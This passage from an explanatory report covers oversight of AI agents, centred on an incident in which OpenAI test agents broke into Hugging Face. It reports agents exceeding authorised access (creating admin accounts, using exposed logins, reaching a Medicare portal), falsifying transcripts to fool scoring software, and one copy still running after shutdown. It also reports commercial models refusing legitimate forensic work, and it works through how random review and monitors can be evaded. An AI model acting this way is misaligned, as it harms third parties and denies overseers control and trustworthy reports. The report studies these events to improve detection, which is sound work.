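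OpenAI took another week to realise that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual use of internal accounts. The alert concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the break-in. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken even longer to find out.

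The two companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing evidence, with each company's records serving as an independent source for the other. Responders at OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It had also come across OpenAI's server name in its investigation.

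Stopping the agents also took days. OpenAI ended the running tests soon after it investigated the 19 July alert, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported they had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

Press reports broadly support this sequence. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai's *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reported on 24 July that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it, citing unnamed people familiar with the investigation. OpenAI said the article contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them, and the later technical report gives much the same dates. One of the article's sources also said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests, a serious claim that rests on that one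 person. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

OpenAI also says the tests lacked a safeguard available in its coding product, where a second model can review risky actions before the agent carries them out. OpenAI ran this reviewer on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate. The reviewer might have stopped the agents if it had blocked actions automatically, but if it had only raised alerts, stopping them would have depended on the people who had let the test continue in June.

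### Why the investigators needed AI to read the record

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to study how the agents behaved. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

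Reading just the messages, at ten seconds each, would have taken 194 hours, or nearly 11 hours a day for each of the three investigators. They also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. METR therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as "often-unreliable", and spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI.

The investigators' conclusions depend partly on those agents. For instance, the software that sorted the messages by subject had trouble telling two kinds of cheating apart, so METR merged them into one category. Some of the agents' communication was also missing from the data. The main numbers are probably sound, since counting messages is much easier than interpreting them, but human experts have not read most of the record.

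Parts of the record may also be false. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, apparently to deceive the software that scored their tests. OpenAI, by contrast, writes that none of the attempts at falsification it observed affected the logs that its scoring and monitoring systems read. The two statements may refer to different records. The discrepancy is unresolved because METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to check its claims.

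Hugging Face faced a similar problem of scale and used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions, which it says took hours instead of the usual days. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the traffic. An analyst watching those logs during the attack would not have been able to read the encoded evidence.

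Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safety rules blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so the company switched to an openly available model on its own computers. Overseers who rely on AI to understand an incident can lose time when the AI cannot distinguish them from attackers.

METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's detection and response, so the account of who noticed what there comes mainly from the company itself. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine such incidents in more depth, including which safeguards were active and whether the agents tried to deceive people. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

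### Incidents that came to light months later

In September 2026, outsiders were still finding earlier activity by OpenAI's agents. That month Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them from 13 May to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in, but they saw no sign of a break-in. Reuters reported the findings in an article carried by La Nación as *Los agentes rebeldes de OpenAI intentaron acceder a Hugging Face* and by Claims Journal as *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026).

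OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its technical report says that an agent used someone's exposed Hugging Face login that day to look for a biology file, but the researchers told Reuters that the probing went further. The probing took about four months to come to light, and the person who found it worked for neither company.

Wiedermann-Moeller believes OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had detected this behaviour in May. That is possible, but staff saw other signs in May and June and let the tests continue, so one more sign would have helped only if it had changed how they judged the danger.

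OpenAI learned of another case in August, while it was dealing with the consequences of the July attack. One of its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, on 18 June, at least six weeks earlier. In the meantime, the company had investigated the June alert, the July outage and the Hugging Face break-in, all of which gave it reason to look closely at what its agents had been doing. It is not clear from these dates how OpenAI found out, so the case is evidence of a long delay but not of successful detection by people or software.

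### What the cases have in common

The table lists the cases by date, with separate rows for what OpenAI and Hugging Face each noticed about the July intrusion. A dash means the accounts above leave the point unclear.

| Case | First sign | Who or what noticed | How late | Could anyone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2009–2010 (not AI) | Computers that kept restarting | An outside antivirus company | About a year | The operators saw normal readings and had no reason to |
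| Oldsmar, 2021 (not AI, attack disputed) | A moving cursor and a dangerous setting | The operator, by the first account | At once, though he had dismissed an earlier session | Yes, he reset it |
| Yue's inbox, February 2026 | Disappearing messages | The user | As it happened | Only at her computer |
| Bankr theft, 4 May 2026 | A large transfer | – | – | Not in time, but most of the money came back |
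| Probing of Hugging Face, from 13 May 2026 | Oddly formatted files | An outside researcher | About four months | – |
| Medicare portal, 18 June 2026 | – | – | At least six weeks | – |
| Hugging Face intrusion, at OpenAI | Agents' messages and forbidden internet access | Staff in May, then monitoring tools | Nine days from the break-in to the link with OpenAI's agents | Yes, but staff let the test continue in June |
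| Hugging Face intrusion, at Hugging Face | A combination of security signals | Software | About two days until the team cut off access | Yes, after the agents had taken data |
| UK test of an agent, 2026 | A suspicious code contribution | The project's maintainer | Before accepting the code | Yes, by refusing it |

Noticing a problem was often not enough to stop it, and a more sensitive detector would have done little in the following three cases. Yue saw the deletions but could not stop them from her phone. OpenAI's staff investigated an alert but drew the wrong conclusion. Hugging Face's software detected an attack but did not call anyone to respond.

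The people who recognised a problem quickly were looking at something they knew well, such as their own mailbox or project code. This fits the argument that people add context. It also suggests why nobody at OpenAI had the same advantage. A thousand agents working on a hacking test have no normal behaviour that a person would recognise, and one person could not have followed them all anyway.

People outside the organisation that ran the system made several of the discoveries. Hugging Face knew of the attack before OpenAI did, and the maintainer and the German researcher had no role in overseeing the agents they caught. Outsiders can notice what an overseer misses because they have different records or something of their own to protect. But an organisation can't count on them, and they usually notice a problem only once it has reached them.

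The table has too few cases to show whether people or detectors are better at finding attacks. Adding more public incidents would not solve this, because incidents do not become public at random.

### Which incidents become public

Incident reports cover only the incidents that someone noticed. A list compiled in July would have missed the Medicare access, and one compiled in August would have missed the May probing. Lists compiled today presumably have similar gaps. The average delay in published reports is therefore probably shorter than the true average, because the incidents that take longest to notice are the most likely to be missing.

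Successful automated detection can also go unreported. If software blocks a planted instruction before the agent reads it, the company may log the event and tell nobody. The attempts that Hugging Face's defences blocked in July became known only because a later attempt succeeded. Journalists and security companies have good reason to report cases where a person notices something odd and prevents harm, because these make much better stories.

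Suppose 100 attacks take place. Detectors catch 60, people catch 10, and 30 go unnoticed. If half of the catches by people become public but only a tenth of those by detectors, the public record contains five catches by people and six by detectors. A reader would conclude that people catch nearly half of all attacks, when they catch 10%. She would also see none of the 30 attacks that went unnoticed. With other figures the record could overstate the detectors' share instead, and she could not tell from the published cases alone whose share it overstates.

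Arctic Wolf's press release shows how the more appealing story can spread. After describing the maintainer's refusal, it says of three sets of incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, that "the thing that actually stopped the worst outcome was a human". People at Hugging Face did cut off the agents' access, but the company reports that software had detected the attack and that the agents had already taken data. Arctic Wolf sells the combination of AI and human analysts that the release recommends.

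Hugging Face hosts AI models, so it had reason to prefer an account in which AI worked well. Its disclosure of 16 July emphasised that the company had detected and analysed the attack largely with AI. That disclosure mentioned faster alerting among the improvements, but the longer timeline of 27 July added that nobody had called the person on duty. Both documents can be accurate and still give readers different ideas of what worked.

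Hindsight also makes early signs within each report look like obvious warnings. Investigators know how the incident ended and look for the signs that led up to it, but at the time those signs were mixed with others that led nowhere. The on-call staff's decision about the June alert at OpenAI seems hard to excuse now, but it would have been an ordinary mistake if they had dealt with hundreds of similar alerts from hacking tests, all harmless, and a much worse one if such alerts were rare.

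The UK test avoids part of this difficulty because researchers know the number of runs. The agent took unauthorised action in 10 of more than 100 runs, whether or not anyone on the receiving end noticed. To measure human oversight from this, researchers would have to record, for each of those 10 runs, whether a person had a chance to see the action and whether they did anything about it. OpenAI could do something similar with its own archive by counting how many alerts its staff dismissed in June and how many of those turned out to be real.

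## Ways to combine automated detection with human judgment

At Hugging Face, software detected the July intrusion, but nobody called the person on duty, and the agents took data in the meantime. An organisation that uses both detectors and overseers has to decide which of them judges an event and which may act on it. Simply adding a person to a good detector may not help. In many experiments, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone.

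### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people alone, an AI system alone and the two together did a task, which gave 370 results in total. The researchers put these on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. Zero means no difference, and 0.5 is usually considered a medium difference.

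People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The loss appeared in tasks where people chose between set options (g = −0.27), and deciding whether an alert is real is such a task.

How well people and AI performed together depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People spotting fake reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, while people identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They suggest this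 is likely because people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore the advice.

Newer AI might have changed this. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human supervision of AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. However, the loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a larger analysis of experiments with generative AI. AI agents found and read the studies, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement. The researchers checked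 only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so the agents may have made undetected errors.

These averages apply only partly to attack detection. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. An analyst reviewing alerts works in a similar way, but an overseer who watches a water tank independently of the software does not. If attacks are rare, average accuracy can also rise while more attacks get through. An adaptive attacker can change whether the person or the software is better at detection by finding an attack that fools only one of them. Other research on human–AI teams is further removed from security. According to *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), a review of such experiments, the most common set-up is one person and one AI playing a game.

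AI may already be better than human analysts at some security work. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, reports that an agent recognised 97.1% of 475 real attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of 319 false alarms. It gives 85% to 90% and 70% to 80%, respectively, as typical for experienced analysts. The analysts' figures come from general operational data, not the same cases, so the comparison is rough. If it is correct, giving an analyst the final decision on every alert would probably let more attacks through.

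*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) uses a model of a defended network to calculate how human review affects the response to attacks and harmless events. With minimal review, the defence acts on 97.1% of attacks and 12.6% of harmless events. If an analyst who recognises 90% of attacks reviews every alert, the figures fall to 88.5% and 0.7%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. With ten attacks among a million events, full review would miss about one more attack and prevent about 119,000 unnecessary interventions, but analysts would have to review some 143,000 alerts.

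Software can also support an analyst without giving a verdict. *ContextBuddy* (2025) used computer-simulated analysts to test a tool that suggests which further information to look up about a possible intrusion. Analysts with the tool did better than analysts without it, even when they adopted its suggestions at random. The test compared them only with analysts working alone, not with the best available software.

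### Three layers of oversight

If software is better at judging single alerts, people may be more useful doing work that the software does not do. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight often needs at least three layers, which differ in what people look at and what they can change. In real-time oversight, a person watches single outputs and can correct or stop them before they cause harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on a patient. In systemic oversight, people look at many cases together, and a developer who finds that a model has drifted can retrain it. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might order that a model be retrained because of patients' reports.

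Gaube and colleagues do not assign particular attacks to layers, but their definitions suggest which layer would reveal each kind. A sudden hijack calls for real-time oversight. If a planted message makes the email assistant forward 50 files in a row, a developer may see a clear spike in next week's statistics, but the files will already have been sent. A person or a program has to be able to halt the assistant after the first few.

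Slow data poisoning can pass unnoticed in real time because each output looks reasonable. Suppose an attacker keeps adding false examples to the training data for a company's invoice checker, and every month the checker accepts slightly more inflated invoices from one supplier. A clerk who sees one invoice at a time has little reason to object. A developer who compares a year of approvals by supplier could see the trend, stop the retraining and go back to an earlier model. The developer needs to compare the approvals with a reliable reference, such as invoices that auditors have checked by hand, because the checker's own records may show only that its confidence has risen.

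Compliance oversight should catch missing logs. A clerk using the system sees the same screen whether or not it is recording its actions, and statistics calculated from the remaining logs may look normal. A compliance officer who checks the logs against a list of records the company must keep would notice that Tuesday afternoon's log is missing. She could suspend the system until the recording works again, but she could not tell from the gap alone whether an attacker deleted the log or a disk was full.

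The layers help only if people pass on what they find, which did not happen at OpenAI with the agents' message board. Gaube and colleagues recommend writing down who monitors what and who can act, and they tried a template for this in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem for the other to handle. These exercises show that organisations can use the template to find gaps in a plan, but they did not measure whether overseers then caught more problems, and none involved an attack.

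Gaube and colleagues also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI agents interact. Developers might need to build limits into such systems before anyone uses them.

### When to ask an operator for a check

A person in the real-time layer does not have to watch continuously if software can work out when a check would be most useful. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to drone operators who compare a camera picture with a map. It models a flight as a game on a map divided into squares.

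The drone and its operator play against the attacker, and chance decides whether a check succeeds. At each turn the drone chooses one of eight directions. The attacker can bend its course slightly, so that a drone steering north moves north-west, north or north-east. Elfar and colleagues assume that software would detect any larger change. The attacker knows the drone's true position, but the drone has only the position its navigation system reports, and the gap between the two can grow with every move. When the operator checks, the drone corrects its position if he judges correctly and flies on with the error if he does not.

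Standard software for solving such games assumes that all players can see the whole state of the game, so it would produce a plan in which the drone reacts to attacker moves it cannot see. Elfar and colleagues solved this by changing the order of the moves. The drone makes several moves in a row, the software stores them, and the attacker's moves follow only when a check is due. Because the drone has already moved, its plan cannot depend on what the attacker did.

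The software then looks for the route and check time that give the drone the best chance of avoiding hazards, reaching a waypoint and getting a correct answer from the operator. The model assigns no direct penalty to a check, but checks add distance, mission time and work for the operator. Planners can limit these effects by capping the number of checks.

In a test on a map of 100 squares, the plan could guarantee a lower chance of a correct answer the longer the drone waited to ask. Asking after six moves kept the detour comparatively short and gave a similar chance of a correct answer to asking after seven or eight. With four checks or fewer in the whole mission, the plan could not guarantee any chance of reaching the target against the most damaging attack. Building the model took under three seconds for a plan of three moves and about an hour and a half for a plan of eight.

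The experiment at Duke University provided evidence that people can do such checks, but the model's probabilities came from a separate survey in which people rated how similar 100 pairs of places looked. Elfar and colleagues trained software to predict these ratings from features such as roads and buildings. In the model, an operator therefore tends to succeed where the true and reported places look different. The model does not use the 78% detection rate from the Duke experiment.

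Participants looked at pictures and said which of two places they would be less likely to confuse with the target. One group preferred places on the route that the model rated safer. Another group showed no clear preference, and its members said they had too little time to look at both pictures. The model leaves out time pressure and the operator's skill and workload, and nobody flew the finished plans against a simulated attack with operators on duty.

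The idea could still be useful for AI agents. An approval prompt is most informative when the user can judge the action from her own knowledge, and it has to appear before the action does damage. For example, the email assistant's user can easily say whether she wants to send a private file to an address she has never written to, but she is much less able to judge the 41st step of a plan she has not followed.

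### A worked example with random review

Suppose a company's AI agent takes 10,000 actions a day. About 100 are irreversible, such as payments and messages to outsiders, and these wait for a person's approval. A detector checks every action and can halt the agent immediately without human approval. A person reviews a random 1% of the remaining 9,900 actions. At five minutes each, these 99 reviews take just over eight hours.

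Now suppose that 50 of the 9,900 actions are malicious and the detector has missed them all. Each has a 99% chance of staying out of the sample. The chance that all 50 stay out is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, so:

P(at least one reviewed) = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

The reviewer may also look at a malicious action and see nothing wrong. If she recognises 78% of those she sees, as the drone operators did, each malicious action has a 0.78% chance of discovery:

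P(at least one recognised) = 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.78)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.32

If the attack continued at this rate, the chance of discovery would reach about 86% after five days and 250 malicious actions. A single malicious action has less than a 1% chance of discovery. Random review can therefore expose an attack that goes on for days, such as one that quietly alters customer records. It offers almost no protection against an attack that needs only one action, which is why irreversible actions are held back.

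The calculation assumes that the attacker cannot predict which actions the reviewer will see, that each malicious action looks wrong by itself, and that the reviewer's mistakes are independent. The 78% is probably too high for two reasons. Only one in 200 actions in this pool is malicious, which is far lower than the share of real attacks among the drone operators' warnings. The detector has also already missed all 50 malicious actions.

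If the reviewer also wrongly suspected 16% of harmless actions, she would raise about 16 false alarms a day and recognise a malicious action about once every two and a half days. Because malicious actions are rare, only about 2% of her suspicions would be correct.

The company could review more actions. To have a 90% chance of discovering the attack within a day, it would have to review almost 6% of the pool, or about 570 actions, which would take nearly 48 hours of work. It could also concentrate on risky actions. If all 50 malicious actions belonged to a risky tenth of the pool, and the reviewer did all 99 of her reviews there, the chance of discovery would rise from 32% to about 98%. An attacker who knew this would choose actions from the other nine tenths, so the company should keep some reviews random.

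The reviewer's chance of catching an attack also depends on whether she samples single actions or whole tasks. A single action may look harmless without the steps around it. If she reads whole tasks, she can see, for example, that the agent opened a stranger's message just before it changed a bank account number. But if all 50 malicious actions occur in one task and she reviews 1% of tasks, she has about a 1% chance of seeing any of them.

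Under this arrangement, the reviewer does not have to confirm an alert before the software acts, so her mistakes cannot delay a halt. She can still undo the benefit by restarting a hijacked agent. The detector's false alarms do more harm, because they now interrupt work. If it flagged 0.1% of harmless actions, it would halt the agent about ten times a day. The company would probably have the detector suspend only the task that triggered the alert.

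### Keeping overseers capable

The reviewer in this example spends a whole working day reading actions that are nearly all harmless. Bainbridge thought people could not do this kind of work well for long. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues list measures that might help. They ran no trials, but experiments on other tasks support some of the measures.

| Measure | What it involves | State of the evidence |
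|---|---|---|
| Deliberate pauses | The overseer has to stop, answer a question or record her own view before she sees the agent's | Partly tested: an interrupting alert helped users of compromised agents notice more attacks, though they still missed most |
| Breaks and rotation | Limits on session length, and regular changes of task or shift | Proposed for AI agents |
| Practice without automation | The overseer regularly does the underlying work unaided | Proposed by Bainbridge for control rooms and by Mitchell and colleagues for AI agents |
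| Planted test cases | Someone inserts known errors to see whether the overseer catches them | Partly tested: in visual searches, bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, but raised false alarms |
| Independent stop control | The overseer can halt the agent without its cooperation | Engineers can test the mechanism, but the experiments with agent users did not test whether people use it in time |

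A deliberate pause can require the overseer to write down her own judgement before seeing the agent's, so that she cannot simply adopt it. The software might also prompt her, before a risky step, to say what evidence would change her mind. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so users may switch such pauses off if a company lets them.

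Planted test cases can make problems less rare for the overseer and measure how well she detects them, which her approval rate cannot show. Measuring this accurately takes time. If one of the 99 actions she reviews each day is a planted test, she sees about 20 in a working month. If she catches 16 of them, her true detection rate could plausibly be anything from 56% to 94%. The result also applies only to attacks that resemble the tests. An overseer who knows about the tests may mistake a real attack for one, so whoever runs them needs a way to tell her quickly which it is.

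Mitchell and colleagues also suggest measuring overseers' behaviour, for example whether their reviews get shorter while they approve as much as before. One of their new proposals is to track whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise. In the experiment with programmers, people spent longer on tasks where they caught the flaw, which is some reason to measure time. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that collecting such data amounts to workplace surveillance, and that overseers may change their behaviour just to score well, for example by leaving each review open for an extra minute when they know they are being timed.

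Even a rested and well-trained overseer needs a way to stop an agent. Summer Yue, for example, could not stop hers from her phone. A stop control should revoke the agent's credentials or end its program, and engineers should test it on every running copy, since OpenAI missed one when it shut its agents down. Ditz and colleagues, several of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argue that attackers can also target the channels through which people oversee AI, so these channels need protection too.

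### Whether people should approve each action

Many security specialists no longer want people to approve each action an AI system takes. *Securing AI-native systems beyond human-in-the-loop controls*, from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that a reviewer can read ten outputs a day closely but, when faced with 100,000, "approves whatever arrives". For the most autonomous systems, it describes people setting policy and reviewing outcomes weekly or monthly. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), from the Black Hat security conference, expects companies to deploy thousands of agents. At the same conference, Emily Choi-Greene of ClearlyAI recommended narrowing agents' tasks and tools instead of expecting them to follow orders perfectly, according to SC Media's *Black Hat* (2026).

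Unlike approval prompts, limits of this kind work even when nobody is paying attention. An email assistant that can write only to addresses in the company's directory cannot forward a file to a stranger, even if a planted message contains instructions to do so. A person sets the limit once and can decide carefully, without time pressure. However, the limit also prevents the assistant from answering new customers.

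Some of the strongest statements against human approval concern AI that defends networks. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) quotes Francis deSouza of Google Cloud, who called human involvement in many defence processes "just too slow when you have an agentic attack". PayPal's security chief said that his company had already removed people from some decisions in which it had high confidence. The argument is persuasive for blocking an intruder, since every minute of waiting helps the attacker and staff can usually unblock a connection later. It does not apply to an agent sending money or deleting records, because waiting usually only delays the work, while a wrong action may be impossible to reverse.

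Others are more reluctant to remove people from security decisions. Erez Yalon of the security company Checkmarx told IT Brew that many organisations are not mature enough to let AI control their security. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical operations.

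Randall Degges of the company Snyk proposed a test to IT Brew for deciding when an AI's decisions no longer need human review. A company would log the decisions, have a reviewer mark whether they agree with each one, and remove the reviewer as agreement approaches 100%. This could work for routine decisions, but it is a poor test for rare attacks. If 10 of 10,000 decisions concerned real attacks, and the AI got those ten wrong and everything else right, a perfect reviewer would still agree with it 99.9% of the time. The company would have to score the attacks separately, and would need enough of them, real or staged, for the score to be reliable.

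As a middle position, Mitchell and colleagues would let an agent act freely within set limits, show the user a completed batch of related changes for review, and require explicit verification before consequential steps. Reviewing a batch makes it easier to see how actions fit together. But this review comes too late for a payment that has already gone through, so irreversible actions still need a decision beforehand.

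Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would reduce the number of prompts, but Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command suggests that it would not make people good at answering them. Each prompt should therefore give the user information to check that does not come from the agent, such as the recipient's address from the mail server's records. For large payments, a company might require a phone call to the person who supposedly ordered them.

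Companies can also make more actions reversible. If the mail server holds messages to new addresses for ten minutes, the user or a detector has time to cancel them. If the agent can only move files to an archive, the user can restore any it removes by mistake. Neither measure would help once a pump has delivered a drug, so the decision to allow the dose has to come before delivery.
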